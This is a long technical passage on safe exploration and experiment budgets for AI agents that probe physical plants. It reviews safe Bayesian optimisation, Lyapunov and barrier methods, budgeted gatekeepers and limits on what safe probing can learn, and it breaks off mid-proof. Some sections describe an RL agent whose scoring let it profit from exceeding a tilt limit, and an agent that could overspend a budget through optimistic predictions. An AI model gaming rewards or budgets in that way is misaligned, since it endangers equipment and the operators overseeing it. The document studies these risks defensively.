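The matrix $K_t$ contains the kernel's values for each pair of tested settings, $R$ describes the measurement noise, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance used in the model. The problem is $B$, an upper limit on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This norm grows as the function becomes larger or more jagged, as measured by the kernel.

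| Multiplier | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, $\beta=2$ | 2,862 |
| Proven formula, with $B$ a quarter of the true norm | 1,338 |
| Proven formula, with the true norm | 0 |

The two runs with the proven formula used a permitted failure probability of 1%, which allows about 100 unsafe runs. With the wrong $B$, more than 13 times that many runs were unsafe. A 99% guarantee therefore covers unlucky noise but not the chance that someone chose the wrong $B$.

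Choosing $B$ for the tank would be easy if the kernel allowed only straight lines through the origin, $k(u,u')=uu'$. A response $\theta u$ would then have norm $|\theta|$, so $B$ would be the maximum gain, 3. For flexible kernels, which suit unknown curves, the norm doesn't correspond so simply to a physical quantity. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. Choosing a very large $B$ doesn't solve the problem, because it can widen the bounds until the algorithm stops exploring, and users still have no good way to judge which value would be large enough.

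Their replacement, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. After measuring $y$ at setting $x$, it accepts a new setting $x'$ if

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. The proof is short. The true value at $x$ is at least $y-E$, and it cannot fall by more than $L\,d(x,x')$ on the way to $x'$. If $L$ and $E$ are correct and the starting settings are safe, every test is safe, with no probability attached.

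Suppose the tank's thermometer is never wrong by more than 1 °C and reads 82.4 °C at 2 kW. The true temperature is at most 83.4 °C, which leaves a margin of 2.6 °C, so the power limit rises by 0.87 kW. But normally distributed errors have no maximum. With a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, about one reading in 20 is wrong by more than 1 °C. Setting the error bound $E$ to 2 °C covers almost all errors but cuts the increase to 0.53 kW.

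LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to test next, so a poor model can waste tests but cannot make an unsafe setting look safe. This separation would suit an AI agent, which could choose the experiments while a fixed program outside the agent calculated the safe region from $L$, $E$ and the readings.

SafeOpt's proof that it finds the best reachable setting does not carry over to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore properly in some unusual cases. They saw no such failures in extensive tests on synthetic functions, where LoSBO performed well against SafeOpt with the proven formula.

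LoSBO still needs $L$. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter paper for control engineers. Estimating it from experiments would be circular, because those experiments already have to be safe.

Even a correct $L$ can make progress slow, because it has to bound the function's steepest slope. The crane load described earlier swings by up to $1/(2\zeta)$ cm when the trolley moves back and forth by 1 cm, where $\zeta$ is the damping ratio. If an agent adjusts a controller that changes the damping, the same small change in $\zeta$ affects the swing about six times as much at $\zeta=0.02$ as at 0.05. An $L$ large enough for both would make the permitted changes at 0.05 about six times smaller than they need to be.

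### From fixed settings to a moving plant

SafeOpt treats each test as a separate trial of one setting. On a running plant, each input also changes the state from which the next experiment starts, so the safe region must be defined over the plant's states as well as its inputs.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a Lyapunov function to expand the range of permitted probes with a guarantee of stability. The method starts with a rough model and a controller that stabilises the plant near its resting state. A Gaussian process learns the model's errors. The method then divides the possible states into a grid and checks whether the Lyapunov function falls at each grid point, even for the worst model within the confidence bounds. An extra margin covers the states between grid points.

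The method then finds the largest value $c$ for which every state with $V(x)\le c$ passes the check. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the controller can bring the plant back to rest from every state in this region, provided the confidence bounds are valid. New data narrow the bounds, so the region can grow, and the method also adjusts the controller to make the region as large as possible. In a simulated test, the method improved a neural network that balanced an inverted pendulum, and the pendulum never fell.

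Later methods require different kinds of starting knowledge. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that explores without resetting the plant between experiments. It accepts a plan only if, under every model that fits the data, the plan respects the limits and returns the plant to a known safe set.

Among the plans that pass, the method selects one that would reach a poorly understood state under at least one plausible model. The measurements are informative even if the plant goes somewhere else, because the difference shows that the model was wrong along the way. In the version designed to maximise performance, the agent can choose a new plan as soon as it has useful data. It always has a route back to the safe set but does not have to take it.

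With probability at least $1-\delta$, the plant respects its limits at all times, exploration ends after a finite number of rounds, and the resulting controller performs close to the best one that safe exploration can reach. The method needs to know at the start:

- a norm bound $B$ for each part of the dynamics, and limits on the noise and on how sharply the dynamics can change
- a safe set in which a known controller can keep the plant indefinitely
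- that the plant can move between any two states in that set within a limited time
- for near-optimal performance, an accurate model inside that set

Prajapat and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated car racing and drone flight.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) studies plants whose motion is random, such as a drone in turbulence. Its method doesn't need a model of the plant, but it does need one control known to be safe, one known to end where the plant can be reset, smooth dynamics, and bounds on the relevant norms. The method runs each chosen control several times to estimate the probability that the plant stays within its limits and the probability that it can be reset at the end. It then tries the most uncertain control for which cautious estimates of both probabilities are high enough, and stops when the remaining uncertainty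 falls below a threshold.

The need for resets rules out many continuously running plants. Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur. The method's safety condition also caps only the probability that the plant is outside its limits at any one moment, not the probability that it leaves them at some point during a run. If independent disturbances at ten moments each had a 1% chance of pushing the plant out, the chance of at least one violation would be nearly 10%. The method is guaranteed to meet this condition only with high probability. Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested it on a simulated system with two state variables.

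Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, address what happens when the model is so uncertain that a safety filter cannot approve any input. Most methods would hand over to a backup controller, but theirs does not require one. It starts with a control barrier function $h$. As long as possible, it chooses inputs that satisfy

$$\dot h_{\text{low}}(x,u)\ge-\alpha h(x)+\frac{\epsilon}{2},$$

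where $\dot h_{\text{low}}$ is the lowest rate of change that the data allow and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. When no input passes, the method applies the one with the best possible effect on $h$, according to the upper confidence bound. It measures the result, updates the model and checks again.

The extra $\epsilon/2$ starts this exploration before the plant reaches the edge. The plant's known maximum speed gives the shortest time in which it could cover the remaining distance. If measurements come fast enough, the model becomes accurate enough within that time for the method to approve an input. Capone and colleagues prove that the plant then stays safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, and that exploration ends after a finite number of measurements. They tested the method in simulations of cruise control and a four-rotor drone.

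The method doesn't need a prior model of the dynamics, but it still needs a maximum speed, a norm bound and a barrier function that is valid for those dynamics. It also experiments exactly when no single input has its own certificate. An operator with a trustworthy backup controller would have little reason to take that risk.

Fiedler and colleagues' criticism applies to all three of these 2025 methods because each needs a norm bound for its guarantee. Brogat-Motte and colleagues call this a reasonable minimal assumption and suggest overestimating the bound when it is unknown, which slows exploration. But this advice helps only if engineers can tell what would be an overestimate, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that they usually can't.

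### A test on simulated water tanks

Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, tested a method closer to ordinary process control on a simulation of three connected water tanks, each with an outlet valve. The level in each tank had to stay between 45% and 87%. The method started with an approximate linear model and 200 measurements taken near steady state, and a Gaussian process learned what the linear model left out.

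At each step, the safety layer chooses the valve positions closest to a standard controller's that still make a Lyapunov function decrease under the worst model error within the confidence bounds. The tank levels stayed within their limits for about 2,000 seconds, during which the safe region expanded over five rounds. Without the safety layer, the third tank's level fell to 44.8% after about 131 seconds.

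The violation was small and occurred when the target was 45.2%, only 0.2 percentage points above the limit. A simple rule that kept targets further from the limit might also have prevented it.

The uncertainty estimates are a greater concern. The method needs confidence bounds that contain the true behaviour at the stated rate, but with one widely used kernel, the nominal 95% intervals for the second tank contained only 54.3% of the test values. Another kernel reached 99.9% for that tank but only 27% in a separate test on a simpler simulated system with two state variables. During the first three rounds of safe exploration on that simpler system, the 95% intervals contained just 37% of the test values, yet no violation occurred, so a lack of violations in simulation is weak evidence that the bounds behind a guarantee are valid.

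The guarantee has limits even if the bounds are accurate. When no valve position satisfies the safety condition, the software can relax the condition, subject to a penalty, and the theorem does not cover those steps. Tonini and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee applies to each step and doesn't explicitly account for the risk that accumulates over a whole run. Dividing a total risk of 1% equally among 2,000 one-second steps would allow each step a risk of only 0.0005%. They leave hardware tests to future work.

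### Fewer failures without a proof

Other researchers give up the guarantee so that they can handle plants too complex for these proofs. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, which learns the safety filter. It needs only a definition of failure and an initial set of data.

Dyna-SAuR trains several neural networks to predict the plant's behaviour and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. It then uses this learned model to train a filter that avoids both failures and uncertain regions. A separate agent learns to control the plant behind the filter. The data it collects improve the model and shrink the uncertain regions, so the next filter can permit more actions.

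Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each. In one, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a goal at the edge of its permitted range. In the other, a two-legged robot had to walk. Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with three other learning methods, but did not eliminate them. Each run of the cart task had at most one failure. The method without any safety mechanism had the best control performance on both tasks.

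One failure per run might be acceptable for a laboratory robot that somebody can pick up again, but not for a chemical reactor. The comparison also left out any failures during the initial data collection. On a real plant, those data could come from operating records, which may contain little information about behaviour near the limits.

### Many variables and changing plants

Expanding a safe region becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. SafeOpt checks a grid of possible controller settings. With five settings and 50 values for each, the grid has more than 300 million points. Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid of plant states grows in the same way. Fiedler and colleagues offer LoS-GP-UCB, a version of LoSBO that replaces the grid with searches from several random starting points. They describe it as suitable for moderately high dimensions and tested it on synthetic and benchmark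 functions.

Removing the grid saves computation, but the agent still has to collect data across a much larger space. In the walking task, which has 17 state variables, the region that Dyna-SAuR's model had learned grew less than in the cart task, and performance stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues list exploration in high dimensions as a limitation. For a plant with many settings, letting the agent vary only a few at a time may be more practical.

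Gaussian processes can also become too slow as data accumulate. In the water-tank study, a full Gaussian process with 200 data points took about 66 seconds per query, but the controller had to act every second. An approximate version took less than 0.03 seconds, with prediction errors about 10% larger on average. For the second tank, however, the approximate version's 95% intervals contained only about 83% of the test values.

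A plant that changes over time causes a more basic problem. SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds it has ever found, so its safe region can grow but never shrink. LoSBO also keeps every setting it has accepted, and Prajapat and colleagues assume that their safe set never gets smaller. These choices are sound if the plant stays the same. If it changes, an old measurement can still justify a probe that is no longer safe, just as Feng and colleagues' adaptive shield would keep relying on brakes that had worn down.

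One remedy is to let the evidence expire. Suppose engineers know that the tank's gain can rise by at most 0.05 °C per kilowatt each day. If a test shows that the gain is at most 1.3, the limit $t$ days later should be

$$u_{\max}(t)=\frac{6}{1.3+0.05t}\ \text{kW}.$$

Without a new test, the limit on permitted probes falls from 4.6 kW on the day of the last test to 3.3 kW after ten days. After 34 days it returns to 2 kW, the limit for the original worst case. The agent therefore has to keep probing to keep its wider range.

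This formula covers only gradual change. After planned maintenance, such as cleaning the heating element, the program that sets the limit should return it to 2 kW at once. A monitor that compares predictions with readings can trigger the same reset after an unexpected fault, but only once the fault has affected the readings.

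## How much probing should be allowed in total?

An agent that has to keep testing a changing plant also keeps disturbing it. The experiment budget limits the cumulative disturbance, and software outside the agent tracks how much of the budget has been used.

### What a budget can count

A budget can cover several quantities, and each of them misses something. For the heated tank:

| Quantity | How to count it | What it misses |
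|---|---|---|
| Input energy | Extra power squared, added up over time | Frequencies at which a small input has a large effect |
| Output deviation | Degrees away from 80 °C multiplied by minutes | Wear, and any deviation a faulty thermometer hides |
| Duration | Minutes spent on tests | How large the probes are |
| Number of moves | Changes of heater power | How large the moves are |
| Wear | Estimated loss of heater life | Damage that the wear model leaves out |
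| Lost product | Litres outside specification | Near misses that spoil nothing |
| Probability of violation | Sum of the risks accepted for each test | Errors in the assumptions behind those risks |

A limit on input energy doesn't reliably limit how far the crane load swings. For the same input energy per minute, the load swings about ten times as far when the trolley moves at the load's natural frequency as when it moves very slowly.

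A cap on the total also doesn't restrict how the disturbance is spread over time. A cap of 60 degree-minutes would allow a rise of 1 °C for an hour, but also a rise of 12 °C for five minutes, which would set off the alarm. The budget therefore needs separate limits on temperature, power and the size of any single move.

### Step size against time

Suppose again that the tank settles at exactly 80 °C without extra heat. The agent adds $u$ kilowatts, waits for the temperature to settle and takes $n$ readings with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. It estimates the gain by averaging the temperature rise and dividing by $u$, so the variance of the estimate is $\sigma^2/(nu^2)$. The information about the gain is the inverse of that variance:

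$$I=\frac{nu^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Doubling the step makes each reading four times as informative, so the agent needs only a quarter as many. But it also doubles the temperature rise, $\theta u$.

The agent needs $nu^2=100$ to estimate the gain with a standard error of 0.05 °C per kilowatt when $\sigma$ is 0.5 °C. The table assumes a true gain of 2, one reading a minute and an hour's wait before the first reading. The total deviation includes the periods when the tank is warming up and cooling down.

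| Step | Readings | Temperature rise | Length of test | Total deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 100 | 2 °C | 160 minutes | 320 degree-minutes |
| 2 kW | 25 | 4 °C | 85 minutes | 340 degree-minutes |
| 4 kW | 7 | 8 °C | 67 minutes | 536 degree-minutes |

Raising the power from 1 to 2 kW saves 75 minutes. Raising it further to 4 kW sets off the alarm and saves only 18 more minutes, because the agent still has to wait an hour.

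The total deviation is about $\theta u(n+60)$ degree-minutes. It is smallest at a step of about 1.3 kW, where the readings take as long as the hour's wait for the tank to settle. If the tank settled in five minutes, the step with the smallest total would be about 4.5 kW, which would heat the tank by 9 °C. An agent that minimised total deviation without a peak limit would choose that step and set off the alarm.

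### Least-costly identification

A standard error of 0.05 may be better than the controller needs. Forgione (2013) contrasts two ways of planning an experiment. If $E$ is the disturbance and $V$ the performance of the resulting controller, the classical approach is to solve

$$\max V\quad\text{subject to}\quad E\le\bar E,$$

while least-costly identification solves

$$\min E\quad\text{subject to}\quad V\ge\bar V.$$

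An agent that follows the classical approach tends to use up its whole allowance, because more data nearly always improve the model a little. An agent that follows the least-costly approach stops once the model is good enough. An experiment budget works best as an upper limit, $\bar E$, for an agent that follows the least-costly approach.

In *Least costly identification experiment for control*, Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006) measure the cost of an experiment by its length, the loss of control performance that the probe causes, or a combination of the two. A conference version requires the model to be good enough that a controller designed from it stabilises the real plant and reaches a prescribed level of H∞ performance, which limits the plant's worst response across all frequencies. The 2006 results apply only when the controller's task is to reject disturbances. Most supervisory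 agents would probe while a controller is running, and Bombois, Scorletti and Van den Hof plan experiments for that case in *Least disturbing closed-loop identification experiment for control*.

The tank shows how much this can save. Take the controller that tries to remove the whole temperature error in ten minutes, and suppose the operators will accept it if no more than 10% of the error remains. If the true gain is $\theta$ and the estimate is $\hat\theta$, the fraction that remains is

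$$\tfrac12\left|1-\frac{\theta}{\hat\theta}\right|\le0.1.$$

With a true gain of 2, any estimate from 1.67 to 2.5 is accurate enough. To keep two standard errors within the narrower side of that range, the agent needs a standard error of 0.17 instead of 0.05. The step that minimizes total deviation is then about 0.4 kW, with 57 readings. It heats the tank by 0.8 °C and produces a total deviation of about 94 degree-minutes, less than a third of the smallest total for the more accurate estimate.

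This plan depends on the gain, which the agent does not know yet. At 0.4 kW, the test would need 225 readings if the gain were 1 but only 25 if it were 3. *Adaptive experiment design for LTI systems* (2013) calls such dependence on unknown quantities a key problem of optimal experiment design. The agent can plan for the worst case, or it can test in stages and recalculate the remaining readings after each one. Testing in stages usually takes less probing, but the probing budget still has to cover the worst case, or the agent may run out before it has a usable model.

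### Plant-friendly test signals

Process engineers reached similar limits from practice, since they often have to test a plant while it is making a product. According to Lee, Rivera and Mittelmann (2003), a plant-friendly test signal should be as short as possible, keep actuators away from their limits, respect limits on the size of each move, and cause little deviation from the setpoints. These aims conflict because a shorter test needs larger moves.

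The agent can ease the conflict by changing the shape of the signal. If the tank's temperature without extra heat is uncertain, the agent has to compare at least two power levels. Switching between 0 and 2 kW of extra power gives a standard error of 0.05 after 100 readings. Switching between 1 kW below and 1 kW above normal power gives the same accuracy with half the temperature rise and keeps the average temperature at 80 °C.

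When a signal combines several frequencies, its peak also depends on their relative timing. Four sine waves with amplitudes of 0.5 kW and frequencies in the ratio 1:2:3:4 reach 2 kW if their peaks coincide. Staggering them can lower the combined peak to about 1.3 kW without changing the energy at any frequency, so a budget based only on energy would not distinguish the two signals.

Least-costly plans can also miss one of these requirements. *Plant friendly input design for system identification* points out that they account for output deviations and input use, but not for the size of each input move. Such a plan may call for jumps that the operators would never accept, so the whitelist's limits on moves have to stay in force.

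*"Plant-Friendly" System Identification* (2003) proposes monitoring the test while it runs. This suits an AI agent, which can check after each reading whether the model is already good enough.

### Adding up the risk

Small risks add up faster than people tend to expect. If each of 100 independent experiments has a 1% chance of breaking a limit, the chance of at least one violation is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63.$$

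Let $\delta_i$ be the highest chance of violation allowed for experiment $i$, given everything that has happened so far. The chance of any violation is then at most the sum of the $\delta_i$, whether or not the experiments are independent. If the number of experiments is known, the total can be split equally among them, as with the steps in the water-tank example.

If nobody knows how many experiments the agent will need, the allowance can shrink each time:

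$$\delta_i=\frac{\delta}{i(i+1)}=\delta\left(\frac1i-\frac1{i+1}\right).$$

These terms add up to $\delta$ minus a remainder that shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds $\delta$. With $\delta$ set to 1%, the first experiment may carry a risk of 0.5%, the tenth about 0.009% and the hundredth about 0.0001%. If errors follow a normal distribution, meeting these limits only requires the safety margin to grow from 2.6 standard errors for the first experiment to 4.8 for the hundredth.

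A limit on total probing should account for whether the probes share a source of risk, as well as how many there are. If 100 probes all rely on one upper bound for the tank's gain, and are all safe as long as that bound is right, the risk of an error in it should be counted once, because many of the probes may fail together if it is wrong. A sudden change in the feed could upset any of the probes, so that risk should be counted for each one.

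### The gatekeeper method, step by step

Naveed and colleagues built a budget into the decision about each probe in their gatekeeper method of October 2025. The budget $B$ caps the cost of a vehicle's whole mission, including both control effort and distance from the goal. At each decision the method works as follows:

1. It plans a backup path from the present position to the end of the mission. The tube around this path, described earlier, allows for every permitted parameter value and disturbance.
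2. It plans several informative detours, which in the simulations could last two seconds, four seconds and so on. Each detour balances mission cost against information and has to rejoin the backup path. This step does not check safety.
3. It surrounds each detour with a tube of the same kind and rejects the detour if any part of the tube breaks a limit.
4. It rejects any detour that could take the mission over budget. A detour passes only if

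$$J_{\text{so far}}+J_{\text{backup}}+\Delta J\le B,$$

where $J_{\text{backup}}$ is the cost of finishing the mission on the backup path, and $\Delta J$ is the extra cost of the detour.

5. Among the remaining detours, it chooses the one with the greatest predicted reduction in uncertainty, with a discount for longer detours. If none remains, the vehicle follows the backup path.
6. It updates the range of possible parameters from the new data, plans a new backup path and starts again.

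Including the backup cost in step 4 prevents the vehicle from using so much of its budget on a detour that it cannot finish. Suppose the budget is 110, the vehicle has used 25 and the backup path would use another 75. A detour that adds 8 is allowed because the total would be 108, but one that adds 12 is not, because the total would be 112. If the permitted detour reveals that the air drag is lower than assumed, a new backup path might bring the expected total down to 88. The vehicle would then have 22 left for further detours, compared with 10 before it learned about the drag.

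Naveed and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe and that the planned cost stays within the budget. They assume that the first backup path is within the budget, that the vehicle measures its state perfectly and stays inside each tube, and that reducing uncertainty never raises the cost of the backup path.

The method's tests used two simulated four-rotor drones, each with a budget of 110% of the cost of a cautious plan without learning. The first drone had one unknown drag coefficient. A six-second detour helped to cut the uncertainty by 88%, and the flight's cost was 82.5% of the cautious plan's. The second drone had two unknown coefficients and flew through a narrow corridor, where the safety check rejected many detours. Uncertainty fell by 34% for one coefficient and 89% for the other, and the flight's cost was 81.3% of the cautious plan's. Learning lowered the total cost in both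 tests, even with probing included, but the comparison doesn't show that probing was necessary, because the cautious plan did not learn even from ordinary flight data.

### What the 2026 follow-up adds

In their 2026 follow-up, Naveed and colleagues add the missing comparison. They tested a drone in three simulated settings with different obstacles. Costs are percentages of the cost without learning:

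| Setting | Learning from ordinary flight only | Information added to the objective with a weight | Gatekeeper | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.9 | 91.3 | 64.1 | 0.00 of 16.88 |
| 2 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 77.7 | 0.81 of 12.98 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 0.08 of 13.87 |

Most of the benefit came from learning, which the drone could do without probing. Deliberate detours clearly improved results in the first setting but added about one percentage point or less in the other two. The gatekeeper used at most about 6% of its budget, so the tests did not show how well it chooses when its budget is tight.

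The follow-up instead caps the extra cost of probing without crediting later savings against it. This makes the budget easier to audit, because an optimistic forecast of future savings cannot justify another probe. But the cap applies only to the predicted extra cost. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that the actual extra cost depends on the unknown parameters and disturbances, and that limiting it would require further assumptions.

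They also simulated a racing car with unknown tyre grip. The gatekeeper completed a lap in 76.4 seconds, compared with 77.1 for a car that learned only from ordinary driving and 244.9 for one that did not learn. It spent 10.5 seconds on informative manoeuvres. Controllers that gave information a fixed positive weight spent 71 to 76 seconds on them and were slower, though some estimated the grip slightly more precisely. A fixed weight can keep a controller probing after learning more has stopped being useful.

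The car's safety guarantee is weaker than the drone's. Before each manoeuvre, the software ran 1,000 simulations with different grip values and disturbances, then calculated an upper limit on the chance of failure. The guarantee covers each planning step separately, so estimating the risk for a whole lap still requires adding up the risks of its steps.

A test on a slippery track exposed another problem. With a permitted failure rate of 5%, the software approved a manoeuvre that had failed in 22 of 1,000 simulations, and the car then broke its tyre-force limit. The same happened at 10%, but not at 1%. The simulations drew grip values evenly from 0.45 to about 0.58, while the car's actual grip was 0.45, the lowest value in that range. If most of the 22 failures came from low grip, this car's chance of failure was far higher than 5%.

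The tank has the same problem. Suppose a probe would set off the alarm for 5% of the gains that engineers consider possible. If the real gain is one of them, the alarm will sound every time the probe is run. For limits that protect people or equipment, the check should therefore cover every plausible parameter value, as the drone's did. It should use probabilities only for disturbances that vary from one test to the next.

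### Weights, penalties and abstaining

Other recent methods limit probing without a cap on its total cost. Liu and Khosravi (2026), in *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, choose each input by minimising

$$J-\omega I,$$

where $J$ is the predicted control cost, $I$ measures how informative the input will be, and $\omega$ sets how much cost the controller will accept for information. Separate constraints keep the predicted output within its limits for every model in a confidence set.

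The method's risk accounting is its most useful part for setting a probing budget. The method reduces the permitted risk each time it updates the confidence set, so the total stays below a chosen limit however long the plant runs. Between updates, every input relies on the same set, so the method counts that set's risk only once. If a new set does not fit inside the old one, the method keeps the old set and waits for more data. The guarantee requires a stable, linear plant that does not change, a known noise level and an initial probability distribution that correctly describes the unknown parameters.

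Liu and Khosravi tested the method only in simulation. The output strayed from its target at first, while the controller explored, but tracking improved as the uncertainty shrank. When the target went beyond the safety limit, the output stayed within the limit in the run they show. They ran 200 simulations of that task with different noise but do not report how often the output exceeded the limit.

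The weight $\omega$ sets how much information counts in the controller's objective, but it cannot guarantee a limit on total probing. Liu and Khosravi also found that their information term may not produce enough variation to identify every parameter, so they add a small random signal to the input. With this signal, the uncertainty eventually falls to zero. But the signal never stops, so its total energy grows without limit and would eventually exceed any fixed energy budget.

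In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Experiment Design in Parameter Identification of Mechatronic Systems*, Langschwert, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) train an agent to design the test signal for a simulated laboratory device that two rotors tilt like a seesaw. The agent loses points for tilting the device beyond 30° and many more for tilting it beyond 40°. At the end, it also loses points for errors in three estimated parameters.

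The agents trained to estimate all three parameters broke the safety limit in 6 of 800 test runs, or 0.75%. At that rate, 100 independent runs would have a 53% chance of at least one violation. The 800 runs exclude two of the ten trained agents, which had learned to do nothing. A variant that concentrated on damping, the hardest parameter to estimate, broke the limit in 151 of 900 runs, or 17%.

The scoring helps to explain these violations. The agent lost at least one point for each time step beyond 40°, the same as for a 100% error in one parameter, before any discounting of later points. Typical errors in the damping estimate ranged from about 190% to several thousand per cent, so an agent could improve its score by exceeding the limit for a few steps to get a better estimate. A penalty therefore discourages violations but may not prevent them.

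The agent estimated damping with an average error of 198%, against 495% for the best standard test signal, but its estimate of the device's inertia was slightly worse. It could use the full 24 volts, while the standard signals stayed within 7.2 volts for safety. Two of the three standard signals caused no violations in 100 runs, and the third caused two. Langschwert and colleagues still have to test their agent on the real device. A sensible next step would be to add a safety filter that enforces the 40° limit.

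Nguyen and Huynh's "Diagnose, Recover, Certify" method, published in September 2026, divides its probing into two small budgets, one for finding the weakened actuator and one for measuring the loss. At each stage, it chooses the probe that gives the largest useful reduction in uncertainty relative to the budget it uses. It then either deploys the corrected policy or abstains and uses the fallback.

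In simulated robots, the value of extra measurement probes fell quickly. The performance score after deployment was 0.906 with no probes from the second budget, 0.939 with one and 0.940 with two. Finding the fault took more probes. The method detected 20% of the faults with a limit of two probes before the next task, and 48% with a limit of four. A budget that is more than enough to measure a known fault may therefore be far too small to find an unknown one.

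The decision to deploy was not fully reliable. Actual performance fell below the certified minimum in about 15% to 27% of cases, depending on the test. The highest rate came from a test with faults of a severity the method had not been calibrated for, even though it abstained in 64% of cases. These failures concern performance rather than safety limits, but they are too frequent for an agent to take over a hazardous plant based on the certificate alone. Spending a fixed budget and then abstaining when the evidence is weak is still a good rule, but it needs a better-tested threshold.

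### Stopping, replenishing and authorising

Before a test starts, the software that tracks the budget should reserve the most the test could use, including the return to normal operation. Afterwards, it should deduct only the measured amount. Suppose the tank has a monthly allowance of 1,000 degree-minutes. A 2 kW test that lasts 85 minutes could use 510 if the gain is 3, so the software reserves 510. If the gain turns out to be 1.2, the test uses about 204 and the remaining 306 go back into the budget. Without the reservation, the agent could start a test and run out of budget before finishing it. If the software deducted predicted use instead of measured use, the agent could also run more tests than the budget allows by making optimistic predictions.

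A test should stop as soon as the model is accurate enough for its intended controller, even if most of the budget remains. It should also stop if the next reading would exceed any of the budget's limits, and the automatic stops described earlier still apply. If the plant's response did not match the model's prediction, the agent's estimates of cost and risk are no longer reliable, so the agent should not be able to use the rest of the budget until someone has reviewed the result.

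When a probing budget refills should depend on what it counts. An allowance for lost product can refill every month, because the next month's production can absorb the next loss. An allowance for wear should refill only after maintenance has restored the equipment, because wear does not reverse on its own. A limit on the chance of violation over the plant's lifetime should not refill, although operators may prefer to set a yearly limit and accept that the yearly risks add up. Restarting the agent, replacing its language model or starting a second agent should never reset the count. If learning is expected to save money, as in the 2025 gatekeeper method, the savings should be added to the budget only after they appear in the plant's meter readings.

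The people responsible for the plant should set the budget, as they do the whitelist. If the agent asks for more, it should state what decision the new data would affect, what it has learned from the tests so far, and why ordinary operating data would not be enough. The drone results suggest that ordinary data will often be enough, which would make the experiment unnecessary. Engineers should also keep a separate reserve, released only by an operator, for diagnosing faults. Otherwise, an agent that has used up its allowance on small improvements may have nothing left when a heater fails. No budget should cover a probe that could cause irreversible damage, however little harm it would do on average.

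## What can safe experiments never find out?

A larger budget helps only if the probes it allows can answer the agent's question. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) proves that an agent cannot safely answer some questions, however long it probes, because any probe strong enough to answer them would be unsafe if one of the possible answers were true. The paper includes calculated and simulated examples but no hardware tests.

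### Commitment

Saligrama requires uniform safety, which means that a single policy (a rule that chooses each action from past data) must keep the chance of any violation below a permitted risk under every model that was plausible at the start. The policy may treat two plants differently once their data differ, but the guarantee must cover both. Regret is how much worse the policy performs than an oracle, an imaginary controller that obeys the same limits but knows the true model.

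Suppose a device is either healthy or worn, and only a healthy one can survive long periods at full power. Commitment is the first action that would leave no safe way to continue if the device were worn. Before taking it, the agent needs evidence that the device is healthy.

Precommitment information is the evidence a controller has before it commits to an action. It excludes what the controller measures by taking that action, because that measurement comes too late to justify it. For example, a driver who tests weak brakes by racing towards a wall learns how weak they are only after taking the risk.

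### Measuring evidence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how well data separate two models. If the data come from model $P$ and the alternative is $Q$, it is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under $P$:

$$D(P\|Q)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\ln\frac{p(\text{data})}{q(\text{data})}\right].$$

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is in nats. One nat corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the true model, and 13.8 nats to odds of a million to 1. For a reading with normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is the squared difference between the two predicted values, divided by $2\sigma^2$. The divergences from independent readings add up.

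### A device with limited headroom

In Saligrama's main example, the agent chooses a command $u_t$ between 0 and $U$ in each of $T$ rounds and earns a reward equal to the command. The device has a thermal margin that must not fall below zero. If $h_t$ is the margin left before round $t$, the command reduces it to

$$h_{t+1}=h_t-\theta u_t^2.$$

After each command, a sensor gives a noisy reading whose average is $\theta u_t$.

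The wear $\theta$ is 0 for a healthy device and, in this example, 0.5 for a worn one. The initial margin is 1, the noise standard deviation is 0.5 and the maximum command is 1. The agent never observes the margin directly.

If the device is worn, the squared commands can add up to at most $1/0.5=2$ before the margin runs out. Each command separates the two models by

$$\frac{(0.5u_t-0)^2}{2\times0.5^2}=0.5\,u_t^2\ \text{nats}.$$

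Safe probing of a worn device therefore yields at most $0.5\times2=1$ nat of evidence in total. Splitting the budget into many gentle probes doesn't raise this limit, because the evidence and the margin used both depend on $u_t^2$. Waiting doesn't raise it either, since a command of zero yields no evidence.

But the reward at stake keeps growing. Over 1,000 rounds, a healthy device at full power earns 1,000. An agent that stays within the worn device's budget does best by spreading it evenly, using a command of about 0.045 in every round, which earns only about 45. The attainable advantage is the difference, about 955.

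### The theorem

Let $I$ be the most precommitment information that any safe policy can collect, $\alpha$ the highest chance of commitment that safety permits on a worn device, and $G$ the attainable advantage. The argument has four steps:

1. Whatever the policy, it decides whether to commit using only the record up to that point.
2. By a standard result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the chance of not committing on a healthy device plus the chance of committing on a worn one is at least $\tfrac12e^{-I}$.
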